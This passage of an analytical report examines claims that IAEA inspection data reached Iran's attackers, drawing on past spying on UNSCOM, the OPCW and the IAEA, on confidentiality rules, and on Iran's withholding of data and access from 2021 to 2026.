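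The Agency's questions can also reveal information to Iran, which harms the state that supplied the tip. Iran can often work out from a precise question what the Agency has received, and sometimes who must have supplied it.

A strike is stronger evidence that Agency data reached the attacker when fewer others could have known about the target. An outsider who puts the chance of such a transfer at 10% should barely change that estimate after a strike on Natanz, because the attacker would have found Natanz anyway. But suppose the target is a workshop known only to Iran and the Agency, which an attacker would have found nine times in ten with the Agency's file and one time in ten without it. The odds of a transfer then rise from 1:9 to 1:1, or from 10% to 50%. Iranian officials do not appear to have publicly identified any such site.

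Clearing the Agency is no easier. Its computers should record who opened which file on Iran, but it can't publish those records because they would reveal what it holds, how it organises its inquiries and which of its staff work on Iran. Even if published, they would show that, in the course of his job, an analyst opened a drawing he was cleared to see, but not whether he photographed the screen. Iran would also have to trust that the published records were complete.

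An independent examiner could do better if both sides accepted one. The confidentiality commission that Iran proposed in 2021 might be able to take a single document, check who had opened it and when, and compare those dates with the alleged transfer. It would need to start from a document that only Iran could supply.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict on the public evidence | What would change it |
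|---|---|---|
| The Agency passed on the names of scientists who were later killed | Unproven. Unnecessary as an explanation for Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi; open for the other four | An Agency paper with one of the four names, in a foreign service's possession before the attack |
| The files of 12 June 2025 prove collusion | Unsupported. The published documents, as described in the press, contain no safeguards information | A confidential Iranian letter in an Israeli file that neither Iran nor the Agency had circulated |
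| Agency cameras helped the attack on Karaj | Very unlikely | The missing storage unit, or a published examination showing a transmitter or altered software |
| Inspection data guided the strikes of June 2025 | Possible as a supplement to other intelligence, but unproven | A strike that depended on a detail found only in Agency files |
| Inspection data guided the strikes of February 2026 | Unlikely for new data, since the Agency had almost none; unproven for older drawings | The same, for a site that Iran altered after its last declaration to the Agency |
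| Grossi knowingly gives Iran's secrets to its enemies | Unsupported. Eslami has offered no evidence | A document or witness showing a deliberate transfer |

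## Have intelligence services got inside inspectorates before?

American intelligence services used a UN weapons inspectorate to eavesdrop on Iraq in the 1990s, and US officials admitted part of it. Iran's claims about the IAEA are unproven, but this case is one reason other governments don't dismiss them outright. Other attempts have followed, including one by Russian officers against the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. The IAEA's own Director General has also been a target of spying.

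### Borrowed staff in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear part. UNSCOM began with almost nothing, not even maps, so governments lent it experts and equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane. Charles Duelfer, a State Department official who was UNSCOM's deputy head from 1993 until it closed, described these arrangements in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

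UNSCOM asked governments for people with particular skills, and the governments usually chose whom to send. Many came from defence or intelligence organisations. Duelfer found this unsurprising, since organisations like the Red Cross do not employ ballistic missile experts. Everyone signed a contract not to take outside instructions or share information without permission, but many inspectors returned to their ministries after only a week or two. Duelfer told an interviewer that a lot of UNSCOM's information reached governments this way.

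Some of the sharing was legitimate. UNSCOM could not have Russian experts assess an Iraqi missile engine without showing it to them. Other exchanges were harder to classify. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office in Bahrain called Gateway, where inspectors stopped on their way into Iraq and sometimes on their way out. It offered maps, secure meeting rooms and food. UNSCOM let each chief inspector decide whether to use it, and Duelfer did not doubt that the four governments learned something there.

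Iraq had informants too. Hussein Kamal, who had directed much of Iraq's weapons work, defected to Jordan in August 1995. When UNSCOM's head, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, brought a Syrian interpreter to meet him, Kamal demanded that the man leave, explaining that Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator at UNSCOM. Duelfer was not sure that the interpreter was that translator, but he later became certain that Iraq was paying someone else on the UN payroll.

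UNSCOM could do little about such people. The UN cannot jail anyone, and an employee it dismissed could appeal and deny everything. UNSCOM could hardly call a defector as a witness. Managers instead moved suspects away from sensitive work.

### The scanners

In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working as an inspector, proposed eavesdropping on the Iraqi units that were hiding weapons. Ekeus approved the idea in 1996. A Washington Post story of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, explains how the operation worked.

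Inspectors carried commercial radio scanners and digital recorders around Iraq, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The results came back too late to catch a convoy, but inspectors learned from them how Iraq organised its concealment. The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies, so recordings that helped UNSCOM understand how Iraq moved its documents might also help Washington find him. Ekeus said he had briefed members of the Security Council on this problem in early 1997.

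In March 1998 the United States took over the operation, which UNSCOM had started. It replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent the intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. Officials said this was safer, because Iraq might have harmed an inspector caught with a scanner. The change also let Washington decide what UNSCOM received. Only Duelfer and Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, could see the material. The NSA returned partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied full ones. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to look at the raw intercepts at NSA headquarters.

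### The camera relays

UNSCOM apparently knew nothing about a second operation, which Gellman (1999) revealed in The Washington Post that March. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites, many of them with cameras. Inspectors at first had to drive out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The Americans who installed and maintained this system were intelligence operatives, and they hid extra antennas in the relay stations to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications.

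Microwave links send a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop, which is hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. A relay station in the right place can intercept it, and UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to put stations in such places. The intercepted messages were ordinary communications between commanders and their forces. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in when an army corps rotated its troops.

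American officials told Gellman that they wanted a source independent of a multinational body. They had considered the danger of discrediting arms control and judged discovery unlikely.

Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. His objection is reasonable, though an antenna would be easy to hide in a radio relay. The account also includes details that others could check. For example, it names UNSCOM's director of operations, Colonel James Moore of the US Air Force, who clashed with the system's designer over how little he disclosed, and whom Washington eventually recalled.

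According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told Duelfer about the relays so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not get in the way. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. In his interview the following year, he said governments had not been inserting people into the staff, which is hard to reconcile with Gellman's account. Duelfer is a valuable witness to how UNSCOM worked, but he is not neutral on this point.

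An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be running a listening operation from the UN's offices. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but got no explanation. Iran therefore had its own evidence of spying under UN cover almost two years before the newspapers reported it. This helps explain why Iranian officials suspected the Agency's cameras at Karaj in 2021, although those cameras kept their recordings on site and had no relays.

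### What officials admitted

On 6 January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported, citing confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, that Annan had evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped American eavesdropping against the Iraqi government. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported the same day that American agencies had worked under UN cover to track Saddam Hussein's movements. Asked whether his inspectors were spies, Butler replied, "Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL's *Iraq*, 1999).

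American officials at first described any intelligence they received as a byproduct of the inspections, as Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*. Within two days they had confirmed the scanner operation and said its purpose was to help UNSCOM, but they still insisted that no Americans on the teams reported separately to Washington. But on 7 January the New York Times quoted US officials as saying that American spies had worked undercover on the teams, in a passage that the media watchdog FAIR later republished.

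When Gellman asked about the relays, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House would not repeat the earlier denials. David Leavy of the White House said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). That is a fair defence of the early scanner missions, which UNSCOM had requested, but if Gellman's account is right, it does not justify the relays, because UNSCOM neither knew about them nor benefited from them.

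Ritter went further in a book, claiming that an inspection team that included nine CIA officers was in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. According to CBS News, the New York Times reported that he did not offer proof of all his claims. Ekeus was more cautious, but in July 2002 he accused the United States of using the inspections to find out how Iraq's security services worked and where Saddam Hussein was (BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002)).

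### What it cost

Iraq had stopped most inspections in August 1998, and UNSCOM left in December, just before American and British air strikes. The newspaper stories did not end the inspections, but they made it very hard to send the same inspectorate back. Early in 1999 the Arms Control Association, an American research group, wrote that the stories might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Butler reportedly said that, if the relay story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers."

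In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The decision reflected allegations that Western intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, in the chapter *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*. Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002. For almost four years nobody inspected Iraqi sites for chemical or biological weapons. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, admitted in 2000 that nobody could say what had happened to Iraq's banned programmes since 1998.

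Duelfer thought that UNSCOM would have failed anyway, because Iraq never wanted to disarm and a divided Security Council could not coerce it forever. He is probably right that spying was not the main cause of the failure. Still, Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, and it gained a great deal when the accusation proved partly true.

### How UNMOVIC changed the rules

In March 1999 a panel led by Brazil's UN ambassador, Celso Amorim, proposed that an inspectorate's relationship with intelligence services should be "one-way only", as quoted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Governments could give the inspectorate information but should expect none back. The panel also advised hiring UN employees where possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

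UNMOVIC adopted both ideas. Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997, planned to end the "borrowing" of experts (Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*). Most of the staff would be full-time UN employees, who could not take instructions from governments, as Ardery (2000) reported in *U-N Iraq Arms Inspections*. In a lecture to trainee inspectors, Blix (2000), in *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification*, explained the other changes:

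- UNMOVIC received 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue under a UN programme, so it could buy its own equipment. It could still accept gifts but did not depend on them.
- It would not eavesdrop electronically, even if its mandate might allow it.
- Inspectors were not to seek information on Iraq's conventional forces unless it bore on banned weapons, and were to keep confidential whatever they learned by accident.

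These rules would have made an operation like the camera relays much harder to hide, because foreign technicians would no longer have built and run the network. The ban on eavesdropping also removed the ambiguity of the scanners, which had served both UNSCOM and Washington.

Duelfer disagreed about the staffing rule. He said a loaned expert who shared information improperly was easier to deal with than an employee, because UNSCOM could phone the expert's government and have him home in two days. A spy is indeed harder to remove if the inspectorate has hired him directly, although direct hiring also makes it harder for a government to place one.

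One-way intelligence has a practical limit as well, because an inspectorate's questions to a government always give something away.

UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for less than four months before the American-led invasion of March 2003, so its rules were tested only briefly. No scandal like UNSCOM's followed. Blix told The Guardian in 2004 that he suspected the United States of bugging his office and home in New York, but he had no proof.

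### A hire car in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and stockpiles for the 193 states in the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2018 it was investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Russia denied responsibility.

That month four Russians travelled to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. According to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*, they hired a car, scouted the area around the OPCW's headquarters and took rooms in the hotel next door, while Dutch intelligence watched. On 13 April the Dutch, with British help, stopped them (Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*). The ministry identified them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

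The officers were targeting the OPCW's wifi. A wireless signal usually carries beyond the walls of a building, so an attacker with an antenna in a nearby car can record the traffic or imitate the network. If an employee's laptop connects to the imitation, the attacker may capture a password and log on as that employee. The minister wrote to the Dutch parliament that the officers were still "making preparations" when his colleagues intervened (Dutch Ministry of Defence), so there is no sign that they took anything.

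The Netherlands expelled the men at once and did not immediately prosecute them, because it considered the operation a military rather than a police matter (The Star's *Four men believed to have spied on MH 17 caught in hacking attempt* (2018)). It did not make the incident public until October. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as "big fantasies" (DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018)), and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called the visit a routine trip (NL Times' *Spies in Netherlands for "routine trip", Russia says* (2018)). The car, the equipment and the hotel booking make Lavrov's account hard to believe. Dutch officials did not claim to know whether the men were after the Skripal file.

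The Dutch also said the team had planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a government laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. Partner laboratories may be easier to get into than headquarters, and the IAEA relies on them too. In 2020 American prosecutors charged other GRU officers with sending phishing emails to people working on the Skripal case, including at the OPCW. No later theft of inspection data from the OPCW seems to be on the public record.

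### The Douma documents

The OPCW's most damaging leak of confidential material came from its own staff. On 7 April 2018 an attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. OPCW inspectors concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. They had found two gas cylinders at the scene, and the damage suggested that these had fallen from the air, which would point to the Syrian government.

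In May 2019 a group of British academics published an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, who thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. WikiLeaks later published emails in which another member of the team complained about how managers had edited an early report. Russia and Syria, which said that rebels had staged the attack, treated the documents as important evidence. Henderson gave evidence by video to an informal Security Council meeting that Russia convened in January 2020.

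The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry, which found in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. Arias said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. A separate OPCW team concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack.

There is no public evidence that an intelligence service recruited either man, and disagreement with their managers is enough to explain their behaviour. Governments that wanted to discredit the OPCW still got the documents. The episode also shows that secrecy can make a dispute worse, since the OPCW left the engineer's assessment out of its report and then had to explain it after it leaked.

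### The chemical inspectorate's secrecy rules

The commission that Iran proposed for the IAEA was modelled on part of the OPCW's secrecy rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex has the same legal force as the rest of the treaty. The OPCW's Director-General must investigate if there is sufficient indication of a violation, may discipline staff, and in serious cases may waive their immunity so that a state can prosecute them.

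| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rules are | An annex to the treaty and a published policy | A paragraph in each safeguards agreement, Article 15 of the Additional Protocol and Board papers that are largely unpublished |
| Who sees a state's data | The state gets 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance | The state can object to an inspector, but there is no known equivalent for analysts |
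| After staff leave | The ban on disclosure continues, and staff also sign a secrecy agreement that lasts five more years | The ban continues with no end date |
| Disputes with a state | A Confidentiality Commission of 20 people from five regions | Arbitration for most disputes, with no special commission |
| Liability for a leak by staff | The annex says the OPCW is not liable | The Secretariat accepts that international law decides |

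The OPCW's rules are better than the IAEA's on procedure, and a state can read most of them, but they are worse for a state that wants compensation. The OPCW's confidentiality commission only considers disputes over a breach that involve both a member state and the organisation, so it did not investigate the Douma leaks. It seems never to have ruled on a case. Iran might still get a more neutral hearing from such a commission than from the IAEA's Board.

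### The Director General's telephone

In December 2004, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats. Three US officials told Linzer that colleagues were searching the calls for a reason to remove him. He had questioned US intelligence on Iraq before the war, and the administration now considered him too soft on Iran.

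Officials who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of misconduct. Some thought he was helping Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others saw ordinary telephone diplomacy. The NSA offered no information and the CIA refused to comment, so the report rests on anonymous sources. But those sources were inside the administration, and the Agency did not seem surprised. Its spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, said, "We've always assumed that this kind of thing goes on."

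The headline said that someone had tapped ElBaradei's phone, but the article does not say where the interception took place. The NSA could have recorded the same conversations by listening to the Iranian end, which no change to the Agency's own systems could prevent.

The report seems to have hurt Washington more than ElBaradei. A European diplomat said it strengthened his position (Dawn). No other candidate came forward (Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*), and the Agency reappointed him in 2005. The more lasting damage was probably to candour, because Iranian officials now had reason to assume that anything they told the Director General by telephone might reach Washington.

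In August 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had spied on UN headquarters and that the IAEA was also among its targets. The report drew on documents taken by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The United States does not appear to have confirmed the report. Being on a list of targets would show that the NSA was interested in the Agency, but would not show what it obtained.

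### Which routes can rules close?

| Route | Cases | State of the evidence | What confidentiality rules can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconded or recruited staff | American experts and technicians at UNSCOM; Iraq's paid informants | US officials admitted the scanners; anonymous officials described the relays; Duelfer vouched for one informant | Much against loaned staff, less against a bribed employee |
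| Interception | ElBaradei's calls; the 2013 target reports | Press reports without official confirmation | Almost nothing, beyond keeping sensitive matters off the telephone |
| Intrusion | The GRU team in The Hague; the theft from an IAEA server in 2012 | The Dutch caught the team, and the IAEA admitted the theft | Limit how much a successful intruder can reach |
| Dissenting insiders | The Douma documents | An OPCW inquiry found against two former inspectors | Punish disclosure afterwards, if the person still has something to lose |

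An inspectorate has most control over whom it employs and who builds its equipment. Independence in these areas is expensive, and UNMOVIC could afford it because Iraqi oil revenue funded its work. The IAEA hires its own inspectors, but member states also pay for "cost-free experts" who work in its offices. Like UNSCOM's loaned staff, these experts bring skills that would be hard to buy, and the IAEA has to trust them much as UNSCOM had to trust those staff.

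Confidentiality rules bind only people who have accepted them, and foreign intelligence services have not. To guard against interception and intrusion, an inspectorate has to encrypt its data, keep its networks separate and collect only what it needs. Limiting each employee's access also helps, because a stolen password then opens only the files that employee can see.

Dissent is the hardest cause of leaks to handle with rules. Tighter secrecy leaves an unhappy inspector with fewer papers to leak but also fewer ways to object internally. An inspectorate could publish a minority view next to its main finding to give dissenters less reason to go to outsiders, but a state under investigation would quote that view for years.

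## What do states do when they do not trust the Agency with their data?

States that doubt the Agency's ability to keep secrets usually give it less information, and the rules allow some of this. A state may keep sensitive drawings in the country, cover equipment during a visit and reject individual inspectors. In 2004 Brazil negotiated terms of this kind for a new enrichment plant. Iran went further in 2021, when it withheld recordings from the Agency's cameras. Since June 2025 it has kept inspectors out of every nuclear site that Israel and the United States bombed that month, and it has not told the Agency what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

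### What a state may lawfully hold back

Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, limits the Agency to the minimum information it needs. If a state considers some design information particularly sensitive, the Agency must be prepared to examine it "on premises of the State." The documents can then stay in the country, provided inspectors can return to examine them.

When a state keeps its drawings at home, an inspector reads them at the plant or in a ministry, checks them against the building and leaves them behind. Because the Agency has no copy in Vienna, a hacker cannot steal the drawings from its computers and a careless diplomat cannot forward them. But the inspector still remembers what he saw and has to write down enough of it to be useful. The arrangement also slows the Agency's work, since an analyst in Vienna who wants to check one dimension may have to wait for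 the next trip.

Article 7 of the model Additional Protocol adds managed access, or inspection under agreed limits. A state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of information that would help others make weapons. The hosts might cover a machine, switch off screens or agree a route through the building beforehand. These limits must not prevent the Agency from doing the work it needs to give credible assurance that the site hides no undeclared nuclear activity. The 2015 sampling at Parchin, where Iranians took the samples under Agency monitoring, was similar, but it was done under a separate arrangement and was unusually restrictive.

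A state can also object to an inspector when the Agency proposes him or at any time afterwards. The Agency then has to propose someone else. The Director General takes the matter to the Board only if repeated refusals impede inspections. This is a sensible protection, because a government that suspects an inspector of spying has few other remedies. It is also easy to abuse, because a state can reduce the Agency's expertise without obviously breaking its agreement. Iran barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more, and Grossi said this removed about a third of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran.

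An incident at the Fordow enrichment plant in 2025 involved both protections. Iran kept design papers there at a workplace that the Agency used during visits. After an inspection on 14 May, two inspectors took some pages to Vienna instead of returning them. In September, the Agency told the Board that it had noticed the oversight, regretted it and returned the pages on 26 May. The pages described parts of the interior, but the Agency said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security.

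On 14 August Iran called the inspectors' conduct a breach of the safeguards agreement and objected to their continued work there. The Agency considered this unjustified because nobody had breached confidentiality. That is probably right in the narrow sense, since the inspectors were entitled to read the pages and no outsider is known to have seen them. But papers stay on site so that nobody has to rely on the Agency to protect them elsewhere, and Iran had to rely on it for twelve days. American bombers attacked Fordow less than a month after the pages came back. Nothing public connects the two events, though an Iranian official might understandably associate them.

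### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende uses centrifuges that the Brazilian navy developed. When the Agency wanted to see them in 2004, before the plant started up, Brazil kept them behind panels, saying it was protecting a valuable design from competitors. Some outsiders suspected that it was hiding where the design or the parts had come from, and others worried that Iran would demand the same terms.

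Brazil and the Agency settled late that year. The centrifuges stayed covered, but inspectors could see the pipes and valves that led to and from them. The deal covered one plant and was made under the safeguards agreement that Brazil shares with Argentina. It was not managed access under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, because Brazil had not signed one. The two countries' joint inspectorate, ABACC, also checks the plant.

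Inspectors can learn a great deal without seeing the machines, because the uranium that goes into a plant has to come out again. Suppose the operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.711% is the isotope uranium-235, and declares that the product contains 4% and the waste 0.3%. The amounts of total uranium and of uranium-235 must both balance, which allows only one answer:

- product: 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3) ≈ 111 kg
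- waste: 1,000 − 111 = 889 kg

Inspectors weigh the cylinders and measure the enrichment. If they find only 100 kg of product, the operator has to explain the other 11 kg.

This check fails if the operator feeds in undeclared uranium, because neither the extra feed nor the extra product appears in the books. He could also reconnect the machines to enrich the uranium further than he declares. Both methods need extra or altered pipework, so access to the pipes mattered more than a view of the centrifuges. Environmental samples give another check on the declared enrichment level.

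The size and speed of a centrifuge determine how much it can enrich. Inspectors who cannot see the machines behind the panels therefore have less information for judging how much the plant could make if its owners changed their minds, and they have to estimate this from the plant's actual output.

Resende was a fairly easy case, because Brazil wanted to hide how its centrifuges worked and the Agency mostly needed to know where the uranium went. The plant's location was public knowledge, and nobody was threatening to bomb it. Brazil also had a reason to settle, because it wanted to open the plant.

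### Recordings that stayed in Iran

In December 2020, days after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament ordered the government to end the extra monitoring Iran had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal unless its oil and banking business was freed from sanctions. Two days before the order was due to take effect in February, Grossi flew to Tehran and negotiated a compromise. The Agency's cameras would continue recording at places such as centrifuge workshops, but Iran would keep the recordings. It promised to hand them over if the sanctions ended and threatened to erase them if the sanctions remained.

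The arrangement was meant to last three months, and the two sides extended it by one. Iran did not formally renew it after that, but most of the cameras kept running, and in September 2021 Iran agreed to let inspectors service them and insert new storage media. (There was a separate dispute over the damaged cameras at Karaj.) Iran began removing 27 cameras in June 2022, when the Board criticised it. The 2015 deal was never revived, and the Agency never received the recordings.

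This must have seemed like a reasonable arrangement in February 2021. Iran did not have to fear a leak from Vienna, and the Agency could have used the encryption and signatures on the images to check whether anyone had altered them. If the parties had revived the deal within a few months, inspectors could have watched the recordings from the missing period and carried on. But the Agency had no way to obtain the recordings if Iran refused, and Iran could use them as leverage for as long as the talks lasted.

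The Agency's main loss was its count of Iran's centrifuges. Cameras in the workshops let inspectors count rotors, the spinning tubes that every centrifuge needs, as workers made them. Subtracting the centrifuges installed in declared plants gave the number that could be elsewhere. Without the recordings, inspectors can still count the installed machines, but they do not know how many others exist. Delivering the recordings now would only partly help, because they would not cover the period after Iran removed the cameras. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could say nothing about Iran's current centrifuge inventory, because it had been unable to check the workshops since February 2021.

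That month Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to give the Agency design information on a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build it. Iran went back to the older version of the rule, under which the information is normally due 180 days before nuclear material arrives. It can therefore build most of a plant before telling the Agency, which leaves less time for the information to leak but also less time for inspectors to ask about it. The Agency maintains that Iran cannot change the rule on its own.

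### From the June 2025 war to the Security Council

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran told the Agency the same day that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors see it. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the Agency cancelled the visit.

That day, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials." Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded site. By the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

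On 2 July 2025, Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Under the law, the Supreme National Security Council decides when the conditions for cooperation have been met. Iran cited safety concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi maintained that no domestic law can suspend a safeguards agreement.

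On 14 August, the day it complained about the Fordow pages, Iran proposed a new arrangement. Under it, Iran would consider inspections of undamaged sites case by case. It would send a report on the bombed sites within a month of the deal, and the two sides would then negotiate the next steps. The Agency wanted the reports and inspections that the existing agreement already required.

Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September 2025. Grossi told the Board that it covered all of Iran's facilities and provided for a report on the bombed ones and the nuclear material in them, and that Iran would carry it out under its new domestic procedures (IAEA). The Agency then gave notice of inspections at four undamaged sites in Tehran and of seven more at Isfahan. At first Iran let inspectors into only one of the Tehran sites. By 12 November they had carried out seven inspections across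 all four and several at the Bushehr power plant, but none at a bombed facility (IAEA).

The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding information on the uranium stockpile, Iran told the Agency that it considered the agreement terminated. Araghchi said the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation", but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already announced the deal was void before it formally told the Agency.

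On 29 January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran answered on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable." On 6 February the Agency reported regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to check the material there.

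On 18 February the Agency offered to examine the new Isfahan plant's design at the site or elsewhere, such as the Tehran headquarters of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. The examination had not taken place when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Inspectors stopped work and did not return until June, when Iran let them into Bushehr.

On 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle the future of the enriched uranium, including by diluting it on site under the Agency's supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. According to the version of the Agency's November report that Tabnak published, a deputy foreign minister of Iran said on 19 July that the United States had stopped honouring its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind.

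**September 2026.** On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions after the 2006 referral, but China and Russia can now veto any new ones. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible." Two weeks later Pezeshkian said that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

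In late October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). He also suggested revisiting the Cairo agreement. Iran replied in a letter of 3 November, which the Agency described in its report of 13 November. Iran refused to discuss inspections while Trump kept threatening its nuclear sites, but reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allowed.

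The same report covered Iran's complaint about the American reward for nuclear information. Iran stressed that its data should not be "disclosed, misused or exploited," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iran was asking the Agency to guard data it already held, since Iran had supplied almost nothing new for 17 months. In most of its formal letters in this period, Iran gave other reasons for keeping inspectors out, chiefly the attacks, the threats and the law.

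Two days after the report, Kazem Gharib Abadi, now a deputy foreign minister, said inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling." The four countries cited Grossi's view that there was no technical reason for inspectors to stay away.

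### What the Agency no longer knows

The Agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. The Agency estimated the other 8 kg from information Iran provided and the plants' past records.

The Agency's standard is to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect within a month that a bomb's worth is missing. By 13 November 2026, it had been unable to do this in Iran for 17 months. It believes more than 200 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it has not been able to verify this.

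Before the war, inspectors had continuity of knowledge over this material. They had measured it, their seals and cameras showed whether anyone had moved it, and each new inspection only had to account for what had changed. Once they lose that continuity, they have to find and measure everything again and compare it with an old estimate. Bombing makes the comparison much harder because some containers may have burst, and their contents may be under rubble or have escaped into a tunnel.

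If Iran eventually shows inspectors 395 kg and says the attacks destroyed the rest, the missing 46 kg would be about a tenth of the stock, a believable loss for a bombed facility. But the whole stock could make about ten weapons, so the missing tenth could be enough for one. Inspectors might find traces that support Iran's explanation, but the longer they stay away, the harder those traces will be to date.

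The new Isfahan plant makes this worse. The Agency still does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, and cannot say how many centrifuges might be there because it has no count of those made since 2021. Inspectors had never been inside, so the Agency has no earlier record to compare with anything it finds.

### A real fear or a pretext?

Iran's defenders and critics agree that it is withholding information, but they give different reasons. Iran says an account of its sites would help the next attack. The Western powers think Iran is using the war to hide its uranium and perhaps to keep the option of building a bomb.

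Fear that inspection data will reach an enemy is a serious argument for withholding it. An Iranian nuclear official made this argument in December 2025 in an Iran Daily interview, *Iran's Nuclear Dossier Still Plagued by Politicization* (2025). He said that if inspectors entered the bombed sites, they would inform the Board, the Board would inform governments, and "confidential, military, and usable information would reach our enemy." The United States sits on the Board, so the information could reach it without a spy in Vienna. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again less than three months after he spoke.

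Iran's behaviour before the first war also supports this reading. Iran declared the Isfahan plant and agreed to a visit, which a government determined to hide the plant would not have done. However, it did not give the exact location, and it announced the plant on the day the Board censured Iran.

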